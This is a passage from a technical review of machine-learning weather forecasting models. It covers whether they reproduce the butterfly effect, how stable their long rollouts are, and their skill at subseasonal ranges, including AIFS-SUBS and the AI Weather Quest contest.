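5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

If the analysis were perfect for everything larger than 1,250 kilometres, the error would take about 10 days. Perfecting the analysis down to 10 kilometres would extend this to 13.4 days, and removing every remaining error would add only about three hours.

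The predictability limit is less certain than the figure of two weeks suggests. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early atmospheric model. The paper also notes that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More complete simulations give limits of 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

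### From clouds to planetary waves

In detailed simulations, tiny differences first grow where water vapour condenses and releases heat, especially in thunderstorms. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that began almost alike have unrelated cloud positions.

Gravity waves and outflow from the storm tops then spread the differences outwards. Part of the disturbance settles into geostrophic balance, in which the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation cancel and the wind blows along the pressure contours. In the last stage, these balanced differences grow from the size of single weather systems to that of planetary waves, which circle the hemisphere. The initial errors in an operational forecast are already large enough to begin in this last stage.

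Researchers follow the growth with difference kinetic energy (DKE), the variance of the winds among the ensemble members:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u is the west–east wind and v the south–north wind. Some papers halve this sum. Most average it over the globe at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream.

DKE is a squared quantity, so cutting a perturbation to a thousandth of its size cuts its DKE to a millionth. In operational forecasts DKE doubles about once a day, and at that rate it would take about 20 days to grow a millionfold. In the storm-resolving simulation that Selz and Craig use as their reference, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. The remaining tenfold growth would take just over three days at the operational rate.

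### Six learned models with tiny perturbations

Selz and Craig tested whether learned models reproduce this growth. They took five perturbed starting states from ECMWF's data assimilation for 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and shrank the perturbations to a thousandth of their usual size. They ran six learned models from these states, and also ran ICON, a physics-based model, at grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 kilometres. GenCast normally draws new noise for each member, which would have hidden the effect of the perturbations, so Selz and Craig gave every member the same noise.

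The learned models failed in two ways, and some switched from one to the other when run on a different processor. In the table, "divergent wind" means air that flows out from a point or in towards it, as it does around storms.

| | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKE in the first 12 hours | Grows very fast | Grows slowly or falls slightly | Grows faster, by widely varying amounts |
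| Where differences grow | In areas of rain | Mostly where they grow in IFS ENS | Almost everywhere, as noise |
| Scale of the largest differences | Shrinks at first | Grows from the start | Shrinks somewhat, because of noise |
| Share of growth from divergent wind | More than 50% | 30–40% | Less than 50% |
| Limit of predictability | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear in the others |

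To find the limits in the last row, the team ran longer forecasts with ten perturbation sizes and recorded when DKE reached a quarter of its final level. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each reduction in perturbation size kept delaying that point by the same amount, as in ordinary chaos.

The limit in GraphCast and NeuralGCM looks more realistic, but it comes from rounding errors. GPUs run these models with fewer digits than CPUs do, and the rounding errors act as random perturbations larger than the ones under test. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM to a CPU, the fast growth vanished. GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five. Selz and Craig could not run GenCast or Aurora on a CPU.

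The small-scale differences in the noisy models also stopped growing far too early. They levelled off at less than a tenth of the difference between two unrelated weather maps, which is twice the natural variance at each scale.

Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, describes the absence of the butterfly effect in these models as controversial. In his experiments, small changes to the initial state could change Pangu-Weather's forecast track for Typhoon Khanun, which zigzagged in 2023. Ordinary chaos would produce the same sensitivity, so Leung would need to show that smaller changes grow faster to demonstrate the butterfly effect.

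### Ensembles that generate their own noise

Selz and Craig suppressed GenCast's random draws, so their test does not show how spread grows when such a model runs as designed. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, by Jiakai Chen and three co-authors, compares IFS ENS with 50-member ensembles from GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS ENS and the stochastic version of NeuralGCM. All the learned models started from ERA5 and ran for five days.

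For wavelengths of about 4,000 and 40,000 kilometres, the spread in all four models grew at the same rate as in IFS ENS after about the first 12 hours. At 400 kilometres, the spread in GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS ENS and IFS ENS had already reached its ceiling at the first forecast step. Only NeuralGCM's spread began at less than a tenth of the ceiling, and it stayed that low.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce the rapid growth of small-scale spread. Their results support this for NeuralGCM, but in the other three ensembles the small-scale spread had no room left to grow. The study also used a single start date, the same stormy day in June 2021, so the finer differences it found between models may not hold on other days.

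Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, examined GenCast forecasts for the whole of 2021, which is much firmer evidence than Chen and colleagues' single case. Differences grew too weakly at planetary scales, where the single case had looked realistic, but grew much as they should at the scale of individual highs and lows.

At scales below about 400 kilometres, GenCast's winds resembled random noise from the first forecast step. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, describes splitting the wind into a rotating part and a diverging part. In real weather the two parts differ in strength at these scales, but in GenCast they were equally strong, as in pure noise. Maps of the jet stream were grainy and lacked its sharp edges. Four versions of GenCast and AIFS ENS had the same fault.

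GenCast's good power spectra can hide this, because noise can have roughly the right variance at each wavelength. Both studies also found that small-scale energy gradually rises during GenCast forecasts but falls in the IFS. Chen and colleagues interpret the fall as energy passing to larger scales, while *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* attributes it to friction and mixing. A spectrum can't show which explanation is right, because it records only how much energy each scale has.

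Chen and colleagues suspect that GenCast and AIFS ENS gain this energy because they draw their noise independently at each point. FourCastNet 3, which uses smooth noise, had less of the problem. Chen and colleagues tested version 1 of AIFS ENS, and ECMWF has since changed the training loss in a way that reduces spurious detail.

Neither study tests the butterfly effect in the strict sense, because the noise these models add at each step is large enough to correspond to the uncertainty of an ordinary forecast. The effects of such noise are weak evidence of what a tiny perturbation would do.

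### Training networks on a system with known equations

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that coarse-graining explains both the accuracy of learned models and their missing butterfly effect. Coarse-graining means that the training data leave out small, fast motions and some variables altogether. Nobody can restore those motions to ERA5, so the team first tested the idea on a toy system, two-scale Lorenz 96.

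It has eight slow variables, X, arranged in a ring and standing for large-scale weather. Each is coupled to 32 fast ones, Y, which stand for small-scale processes. With the team's settings, the slow variables follow

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The product moves disturbances around the ring, −Xᵢ is friction, 20 is a constant driving force, and the sum is the effect of the fast variables. By a common convention, one unit of time in this system equals five days of weather.

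The team trained networks of the same design to minimize squared error, some on all 264 variables and some on only the eight slow ones. The networks used time steps equivalent to 36 minutes (the numerical solver's own step), 3 hours and 6 hours. The table gives the measured growth rates as doubling times. The one-step error is for the slow variables only.

| Source of forecast | Time step | Doubling time of a tiny difference in X | Error after one step |
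|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 36 minutes | 3.8 hours | – |
| Network trained on X and Y | 36 minutes | 3.1 hours | 0.038 |
| Network trained on X only | 36 minutes | 27 hours | 0.0056 |
| Network trained on X only | 6 hours | 30 hours | 0.048 |

In the network with complete data, perturbations grew rapidly, at a rate that depended on their size, much as in the true equations. In the network with only the slow variables and 6-hour steps, every perturbation grew at the same rate, as in Pangu-Weather. But this coarse network forecast the slow variables much better, with errors about a seventh as large.

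This is good evidence that the training data can determine whether the butterfly effect appears, but weaker evidence that the effect reduces accuracy so much. At every time step, the networks trained on all the variables had one-step errors six to seven times as large as those trained on the slow variables alone. Extra information can't make an ideal forecast worse, so these networks must have fitted the slow variables less well. One likely reason is that the loss counts all 264 variables equally, so the eight slow ones get only 3% of the weight. Faster error growth and a poorer fit both contributed to the sevenfold difference, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

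Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. Running physical equations backwards makes friction amplify motion instead of damping it, so tiny errors grow very quickly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted earlier weather with useful skill back to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. In Lorenz 96, the backward forecasts blew up once the training data were complete. The team takes this as a further sign that coarse data don't capture the processes that make weather irreversible.

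### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Pangu-Weather's four networks were trained on the same ERA5 data and differ only in their time step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously on its own, instead of combining them as usual, with one start date per month in 2020 and 2021.

Forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential stayed useful (an anomaly correlation above 0.6) for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. In the 24-hour network, small perturbations grew slowly and at a rate independent of their size. In the 1-hour network, the smallest perturbations grew fastest, first at fine scales and then at larger ones, and the DKE curves came close to ICON's. Rounding noise did not cause this growth, since the team kept full single precision and members with identical starting states stayed identical.

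Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarser data make better forecasts. They argue that a network trained on daily changes learns the average effect of small, fast motions on large ones without simulating the small ones, and so avoids the rapid error growth that they cause. A physics-based model can't do this as easily, because its designers have to write explicit formulas for whatever the grid leaves out.

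However, each step in the error recurrence multiplies the old error and adds a new one, and shortening the step changes both effects. A 1-hour model adds 24 new errors a day, and Pangu-Weather's networks were trained only on single steps, so the 1-hour network was not trained to handle its own output as input. Accumulated model error could account for much of the fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days even if the multiplication stayed the same.

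DKE is more informative, because model errors common to all members cancel when one member is subtracted from another. Its fast growth shows that the 1-hour network amplifies small differences more strongly, but this may be a fault of the network. At the finest scales, the differences grew past the physical limit of twice the natural variance. In the first hours, they were not consistently largest where it rained. Near the poles, the forecasts became so unphysical that Hassanzadeh and colleagues excluded everything beyond 60 degrees latitude. They call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

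Results from two other models also suggest that a short step isn't enough to explain the result. GEM-3, the variable-step model, had similar skill with any step from 3 to 24 hours and deteriorated only with 1-hour steps, which looks more like a build-up of errors than a steady loss of skill from finer data. NeuralGCM takes 1-hour steps but showed no fast growth on a CPU. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step without adding the fast variables did not restore the butterfly effect.

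Training the 1-hour network on longer rollouts would be a fairer test. If the retrained network forecast well but still amplified the smallest differences fastest, the original's loss of skill would have come from accumulated error.

### Analysis errors, coarse data or blur

Selz and Craig attribute this behaviour to the analyses used to train the models. The errors in these analyses are about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in the test. Each analysis could therefore represent many different real states, so the training data do not show what follows from two almost identical states. At best, a network can average over the possible states.

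A one-variable example shows how strongly this limits growth. Suppose the analysed wind has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, and the later wind always lies within A of its usual value. The best squared-error forecast f for an analysed wind x averages the true outcome over all the winds that x could stand for, and its slope can't exceed

|f′(x)| ≤ √(2/π) · A / s

With s = 1 metre per second and A = 10, the limit is about 8, so even a very small change to the starting wind can grow at most about eightfold in one forecast step. In the storm-resolving ICON simulation, differences grew by a factor of about 300 (the square root of 100,000) in 12 hours.

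The averaging in this example resembles blur, and Selz and Craig suspected low effective resolution when they first tested Pangu-Weather in 2023. Later experiments let us compare the possible causes.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the analyses | The effect is missing across very different network designs, all trained on analyses | It is also missing in networks trained on simulations, which have no analysis errors |
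| Coarse-graining | In Lorenz 96, fast growth appears when the data include the fast variables | In Pangu-Weather, the shorter step also brings more model error and unphysical behaviour |
| Blur from the loss | Most of the tested models are too smooth | GenCast is sharper but also fails; ICON at 80 kilometres is about as smooth as most learned models but shows the effect; squared-error networks show it in Lorenz 96 |

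The simulations in the first row come from PlaSim, a simple climate model with a grid spacing of about 300 kilometres. Small differences grow quickly at first in PlaSim, but not in the networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on its output, whether they use squared error, absolute error or diffusion. Because PlaSim's output contains no analysis errors, such errors can't be the only reason networks lack this fast initial growth. They could still be enough to prevent it on their own in networks trained on reanalysis, in which case a finer reanalysis would not restore it.

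Of the three explanations, blur is the least convincing as a main cause. Coarse-graining has the best experimental support, though the cleanest evidence comes from a system with 264 variables. For a model trained on ERA5, coarse-graining is hard to distinguish from the third explanation, because ERA5 is both coarse and inexact.

### Why ensembles can still be calibrated

Today's forecasts start with errors too large for the butterfly effect to matter much. Selz and Craig estimate that when starting uncertainty is above about 10% of its current level, the direct growth of errors in large weather systems outpaces the growth of errors that spread from clouds to larger scales. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, likewise found the cloud-driven process unimportant on average at current levels of uncertainty.

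Learned models reproduce this ordinary growth well. In the test with tiny perturbations, DKE grew at about the same rate in every model after the first two days, including the models that had not reproduced the fast initial growth. Rounding noise doesn't matter in practice, since errors in real initial conditions are far larger.

Training also adjusts an ensemble's spread to match errors in forecasts of past weather, whatever their source. Couairon and colleagues note that, in theory, this includes errors in the starting state. This is how an ensemble such as AIFS ENS can have close to the right spread at 500 hPa even though its small-scale winds look like noise.

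### Where the missing effect could matter

Averages may hide days on which small-scale error growth is important. Selz and Craig name heavy thunderstorms over a continent, and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms, as situations that can spoil forecasts far downstream. *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts* (Craig and Selz, 2025) reports on a project about such cases. If cloud-scale errors cause some of these failures, a learned ensemble could have too little spread on those days and still have a good average spread-skill ratio.

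The effect would also matter more if starting states improved greatly. A centre that used Pangu-Weather to decide whether to invest in better observations would find that each improvement extended the useful forecast range by as much as the last, whereas in ICON the gains shrink once initial errors fall below a tenth of their present size.

Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting states in hindsight for 732 forecasts, two from each day of 2020. This cut the ten-day loss, a weighted squared error, by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts adjusted over 32 days, the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa geopotential stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. They argue that this challenges the two-week limit on predictability, because it shows that a model can follow the real weather for a month from some starting states.

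But GraphCast doesn't realistically simulate the process thought to limit how far ahead weather can be predicted. As in Vonich and Hakim's test on forecasts from 2017, most of the gain was specific to GraphCast. With the same starting states, Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on day 4. The forecasts also ran on a one-degree grid, which is too coarse to represent storm clouds. The result shows how far ahead GraphCast can match a known sequence of weather, but not whether the atmosphere itself is predictable for that long.

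Restoring the butterfly effect would require different training data. Selz and Craig suggest training a noise-driven model with the CRPS on physics-based ensembles that start from tiny perturbations, but they expect this to work only for perturbations of the size used in training. A deterministic model might learn the effect from a single very long, storm-resolving simulation, but they consider the computation required impractical. Even then, the network would imitate the physics-based model's butterfly effect, which nobody has been able to check against two nearly identical real atmospheres.

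## Forecasts beyond two weeks

By the third week of a forecast, the starting state has lost most of its influence, and nobody can predict the day a storm will arrive. Forecasters instead predict whether a week will be warmer, wetter or windier than usual. In an example from Snell, a learned ECMWF model run from 29 November 2026 predicts that the week of 21–28 December will be about 1 °C warmer than normal across most of Europe. At this range, such a forecast means only that a mild week is more likely than usual.

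### What stays predictable

The remaining skill comes mostly from slow, large-scale patterns. One is the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of tropical storms that moves east around the equator in one to two months and influences where tropical cyclones form. Another is sudden stratospheric warming, in which the winds about 30 kilometres above the Arctic stop circling it and reverse direction. Cold, dry weather in northern Europe often follows. Sea surface temperature and soil moisture also change slowly, but their influence is still weak two to six weeks ahead.

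Averaging over a week makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose slow patterns account for 10% of the variance of daily temperature and fast-changing weather for the other 90%, and that weekly averaging halves the fast-changing part's variance. Slow patterns then account for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%, of the variance of the weekly average. The best possible forecast's correlation with the outcome is the square root of this share, so it rises from 0.32 to 0.43.

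The model also needs a realistic climate. If it drifts two degrees too warm by week 4, it will forecast a warm week almost every time. To correct for the drift, forecasters run the model from the same calendar date in past years and compare the new forecast with those reforecasts. This removes a constant error, but it can't restore an MJO that fades too early in the model.

### Two-year rollouts

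A rollout with 6-hour steps needs 168 steps to reach six weeks. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight learned models for much longer, 2,920 steps or two years. They started seven of them in January 2024 and FuXi in January 2023, and checked for three kinds of failure:

- blow-up, in which the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially over 30 days and goes well outside ERA5's historical range
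- loss of seasonality, in which the forecast strays further from the usual weather for the date than ERA5 does when its calendar is wrong by a month
- excess small-scale energy, in which waves shorter than 400 kilometres have more energy than ERA5's maximum for over 30 days

The table gives the number of days until each failure. DLESyM is a coarser model built for climate simulation.

| Model | Blow-up, 2-metre temperature | Blow-up, 500 hPa geopotential | Loss of seasonality, 2-metre temperature | Excess small-scale energy, 2-metre temperature |
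|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | None | None | None |
| SFNO | None | None | None | None |
| DLESyM | None | None | None | None |
| Pangu-Weather | None | None | 126 | None |
| AIFS, deterministic | 268 | 21 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 326 | 156 | 37 |
| FuXi | 5 | 158 | 109 | 12 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |

Some of these times are surprisingly short for models that make good ten-day forecasts. One reason is that they are measured only up to the start of exponential growth, when the values may still be normal. The fault can also be local, as in AIFS, where 500 hPa geopotential grew out of control near the poles but stayed realistic elsewhere.

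AIFS-CRPS, the model behind AIFS ENS, failed sooner than the deterministic AIFS. On average over five runs, its 2-metre temperature began to blow up after 26 days and its 500 hPa geopotential after 6 days. Yet a paper by Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), also titled *AIFS-SUBS*, cites an earlier test in which AIFS-CRPS kept substantial skill up to week 4, so a local blow-up evidently doesn't ruin the rest of the forecast straight away.

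Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into a single unchanging state, probably because it doesn't receive the date as an input and so has no information about the season. Lehmann and colleagues also ran only its 6-hour network, which its developers meant to combine with longer steps. Pangu-Weather would have scored as well as Aurora on a test that checked only for blow-up.

A stable model does not necessarily have forecast skill. A program that issued the average weather for each date would pass all three tests, because they detect only excess variability. In another experiment, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January but labelled it 1 June. Within days, both models' forecasts were moving towards June weather. A model can therefore produce a realistic seasonal cycle from the date alone, without retaining any information about the starting state.

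Even the stable models often produced too few unusually hot or cold days. Lehmann and colleagues counted these days in five regions, using rollouts of Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM for 2021 to 2024. In 21 of the 30 comparisons, the model had fewer such days than ERA5. In the Amazon, ERA5 had 237 unusually hot days, compared with 8 in Aurora and 2 in SFNO.

### Removing noise or amplifying it

In GraphCast and AIFS, errors began at small scales and spread to larger ones. To see how different models respond to small-scale errors, Lehmann and colleagues added random noise as large as each variable's natural variation to the starting states, then compared the results with ordinary rollouts.

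Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Aurora also recovered realistic weather from a picture of a cat in about 50 steps. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but ended in an unrealistic state. In GraphCast the difference between the two rollouts grew exponentially, and AIFS gave mixed results.

A small difference in how much each step amplifies or damps noise can determine whether a model is stable. If a 6-hour step multiplies small-scale noise by 1.01, the noise grows by a factor of 1.5 in ten days, which could easily go unnoticed, but by a factor of 5 in six weeks and about 4 trillion in two years. If the factor is 0.99, the noise dies away. It is therefore hard to tell from scores at day 10 whether a model is stable.

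Damping has a drawback because small differences that are real should grow. Lehmann and colleagues link the removal of noise to the missing butterfly effect. In their tests, the difference between the noisy and ordinary rollouts usually shrank at first, then grew as the two developed different weather.

The paper also tested whether the stable models were replaying memorised weather. Five Aurora rollouts started from different random noise produced different sequences, and the forecast maps were about as close to their second-nearest match in the training data as to their nearest. But at upper levels, the five rollouts varied only about a third as much as the training data.

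### Design choices that mattered

To look for causes, Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO and changed one feature at a time. Four features made a difference:

- **The date.** Without it, the small Aurora stayed stable but had no seasons.
- **Skip connections**, which carry information past some of the network's layers. Without them, 2-metre temperature lost its seasonality after 8 days in Aurora and 78 in SFNO.
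- **The training target.** The small Aurora blew up after 72 days when it predicted the change in the weather instead of the whole new state.
- **Network size.** Reducing Aurora from 113 million weights to 21 million removed its realistic seasonal cycle.

Predicting changes improved SFNO, so it isn't always harmful. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that it may help explain the failures of GraphCast and AIFS, which both predict changes, but they did not retrain either model to check.

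Removing the skip connections raised the one-step error by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO, so ordinary training scores barely reflected the damage. Many other changes had little effect. Aurora stayed stable with a different kind of normalisation, with 3 atmospheric levels instead of 13, and without maps of land and terrain.

Lehmann and colleagues also trained the small Aurora with steps of 6 and 24 hours, on grids of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees. All four versions stayed stable over four-year runs. The two with 24-hour steps kept their seasonality for all nine variables tested, while each 6-hour version lost it for two. The 1.5-degree version with 24-hour steps had the most accurate seasonal cycle, and its design is close to the one ECMWF chose for its six-week forecasts.

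### AIFS-SUBS

AIFS-SUBS is a version of AIFS-CRPS for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and ECMWF now runs it experimentally in real time. It uses 24-hour steps instead of 6-hour ones and a grid of about 1 degree instead of 0.25. It also has extra levels in the stratosphere and forecasts the heat that escapes to space. Less heat escapes over tall storm clouds, so this variable helps to track the MJO.

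Snell reports that the longer step cuts the number of steps in a six-week forecast from around 240 to around 40. The first figure is too high, since six weeks is 42 days, or 168 steps of 6 hours. The reduction is therefore fourfold, from 168 steps to 42.

The longer step limits the build-up of errors, but AIFS-SUBS uses data from only one time of day, so it can't represent the daily cycle of heating and cooling. Its developers hope to return to 6-hour steps, or to predict daily averages.

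Schloer and colleagues trained the model on single steps and then on three-step rollouts. Longer training rollouts did not improve the scores, so the model makes six-week forecasts despite being trained on rollouts of at most three days. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training was important for keeping long rollouts stable.

The developers held out five years of data, 2007 to 2011, for testing because a single year contains too few MJO episodes and stratospheric warmings. They made ten-member forecasts from 300 start dates and compared these with the physics-based IFS ensemble, using the fair CRPS of departures from each model's own climate.

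Overall, AIFS-SUBS matched the IFS from week 2 to week 6 and had smaller biases for most variables. In the tropics, it was better near the surface and in the lower atmosphere for the first two weeks, but by weeks 5 and 6 it was notably worse for 2-metre temperature, 850 hPa temperature and 500 hPa height. The model has no ocean component, and its developers expect that adding one would help most in the tropics and over land. At the longest lead times, both ensembles stay close to climatology, so matching the IFS is weaker evidence of skill.

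The clearest gain was for the MJO. A common index of the MJO combines winds at two levels with the heat escaping to space. For the heat component, which tracks the storms, AIFS-SUBS kept a correlation above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. For the full index, the probabilistic advantage of AIFS-SUBS was not significant after day 12. Both models weakened the MJO too much as lead time increased, but AIFS-SUBS did so less. Five years contain few independent MJO episodes, so the eight-day gain may not hold in other periods.

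In forecasts from 13 January 2009, half of the AIFS-SUBS members predicted that month's stratospheric warming, while no IFS member did. This is only one event, however, and across all the winter forecasts the two ensembles produced similar numbers of warmings (112 in AIFS-SUBS and 98 in the IFS).

A 46-day forecast uses about 200 times less energy per member than one from the IFS, although the IFS has a much finer grid and many more levels. Schloer and colleagues suggest using the saved energy to run ensembles of about 1,000 members. Larger ensembles would make the probabilities less noisy but wouldn't correct a spread that is too small.

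### Spread at three to four weeks

Ensemble forecasts beyond two weeks can have too little spread, even though the right spread should be easy to achieve when little is predictable. An ensemble drawn at random from past weather for the same season has the right spread automatically.

In *SimCast-S2S*, Dang and Mamalakis (2026) describe a diffusion model that takes 28 days of past weather and directly generates the precipitation anomaly for weeks 3 and 4 together, without a rollout. Because independent examples are scarce, they first trained it on 28 climate simulations and then fine-tuned it on ERA5. Training on ERA5 alone gave about 5% more error.

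In tests covering 2021 to 2025, both SimCast-S2S and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had too little spread. Their histograms were U-shaped, and their errors exceeded their spread both inside and outside the tropics. SimCast-S2S's histogram was closer to flat than ECMWF's in the tropics but further from flat elsewhere. SimCast-S2S had a better CRPS in every season, but its ensemble-mean error was only 1.5% lower.

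Dang and Mamalakis note that they applied no statistical correction to SimCast-S2S, while the ECMWF forecasts may have had some. However, they chose one of SimCast-S2S's sampling settings by comparing correlations over the test years, 2021 to 2025, which gave the model a small advantage. This setting trades diversity against stability, so it may also have affected the spread.

A rollout can generate several time steps at once instead of one. *Marchuk* (Kuzhamuratov, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents a flow-matching model that generates four days of compressed weather maps at a time and reaches day 30 in eight rounds. At day 15, its error in 500 hPa geopotential was 786 m²/s², compared with 811 for climatology. By day 30, its error had risen to 809, almost the same as climatology's.

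Marchuk's ensemble had less spread than that of LaDCast, an earlier model of the same kind. Kuzhamuratov and colleagues attribute this to Marchuk's inputs, which cover a full day of weather instead of a single moment and so constrain the forecast more. This explanation is plausible for the first days, but by day 30 a calibrated ensemble should vary about as much as the weather itself, regardless of its inputs. They compare Marchuk's spread with LaDCast's but not with the size of Marchuk's errors, so either ensemble could be better calibrated.

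Longer intervals between maps didn't always reduce Marchuk's error. Among versions with intervals of 1, 6 and 12 hours, the 6-hour version had the lowest error at day 15 and the 12-hour version the highest. OmniCast generates all its days together but still needed extra noise in its sampler to get enough spread, so avoiding a day-by-day rollout doesn't ensure calibration.

### The AI Weather Quest

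Tests on past years always carry some risk that developers have tuned their models to the known outcomes. The AI Weather Quest, a contest that ECMWF launched in August 2025, avoids this risk by collecting forecasts every week before the weather happens. ECMWF counted more than 45 participating teams in the first year.

Teams forecast temperature and precipitation over land, and sea-level pressure worldwide, for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each place they give the probabilities of five categories, from lowest to highest, that are equally likely in the climate record. The score is a version of the CRPS for categories. If F_k is the forecast probability of category k or lower, and O_k is 1 if that happens and 0 if not, then

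RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²

and the skill score is

RPSS = 1 − (average RPS of the forecast) / (average RPS of climatology)

A perfect forecast has an RPSS of 1 and climatology has an RPSS of 0. If a forecaster correctly gives the five categories probabilities of 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26% instead of 20% each, the average RPS is 0.777, compared with 0.800 for climatology, and the RPSS is 0.03. Scores of this size are typical at three to four weeks.

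*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) covers the first two seasons, from September 2025 to February 2026. Only five models beat climatology at both lead times in autumn and seven in winter. The table compares the best model of each type with the IFS.

| Type | Best model | Method | Result against the IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical correction | MicroDuet | Corrects ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Significantly better for all variables and lead times |
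| Hybrid | FengshunHybrid | Combines physics-based forecasts and past observations in one system | Few significant gains except for precipitation |
| Purely learned | AIFShera | A version of AIFS | Few significant gains except for precipitation |

MicroDuet led the overall ranking at both lead times in both seasons. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) describe its two-part correction in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. One part learns the errors in the ensemble's past probabilities for each place and date. The other blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology, and MicroDuet averages the two results. It applies this correction to the raw ECMWF ensemble and to a version that a neural network has already corrected, then combines the two corrected forecasts.

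MicroDuet's RPSS for autumn precipitation was 0.06 to 0.07. The corrected forecasts from all six physics-based centres in the comparison did worse than climatology.

The same correction also improves rollouts. It raised the average RPSS of AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 2025 from 0.03 to about 0.06. Some of this gain may come from the recent observations that the method adds, but a good part probably comes from correcting errors that the rollout repeats often enough for a simple statistical method to learn.

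ECMWF entered the contest with its own autoregressive model, a version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5. Schloer and colleagues found that its average score over 29 weeks was slightly better than the IFS's, but the difference was not significant. The IFS was better for temperature and AIFS-SUBS for precipitation at week 3. AIFS-SUBS had 200 ensemble members and the IFS had 51, which somewhat favours AIFS-SUBS.

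They also evaluated AIFS ENS, which uses 6-hour steps, and found strong biases beyond the medium range. This is consistent with the argument for longer steps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step length, because AIFS ENS also had a finer grid and started from ERA5 instead of the operational analyses it was tuned for.

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers for March to May 2026. CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, has entered both hybrid and purely learned models, so its ranking doesn't show which approach did best. The contest's categories also don't separate rollouts from direct forecasts, so the published results don't show which of the two works better at this range.

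More models beat climatology as the year went on, which Talib and colleagues took as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) later found that most of the increase came from new entrants, while the number of skilful models among regular participants stayed fairly steady. Skill was especially high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, so some of the improvement may have come from more predictable weather.
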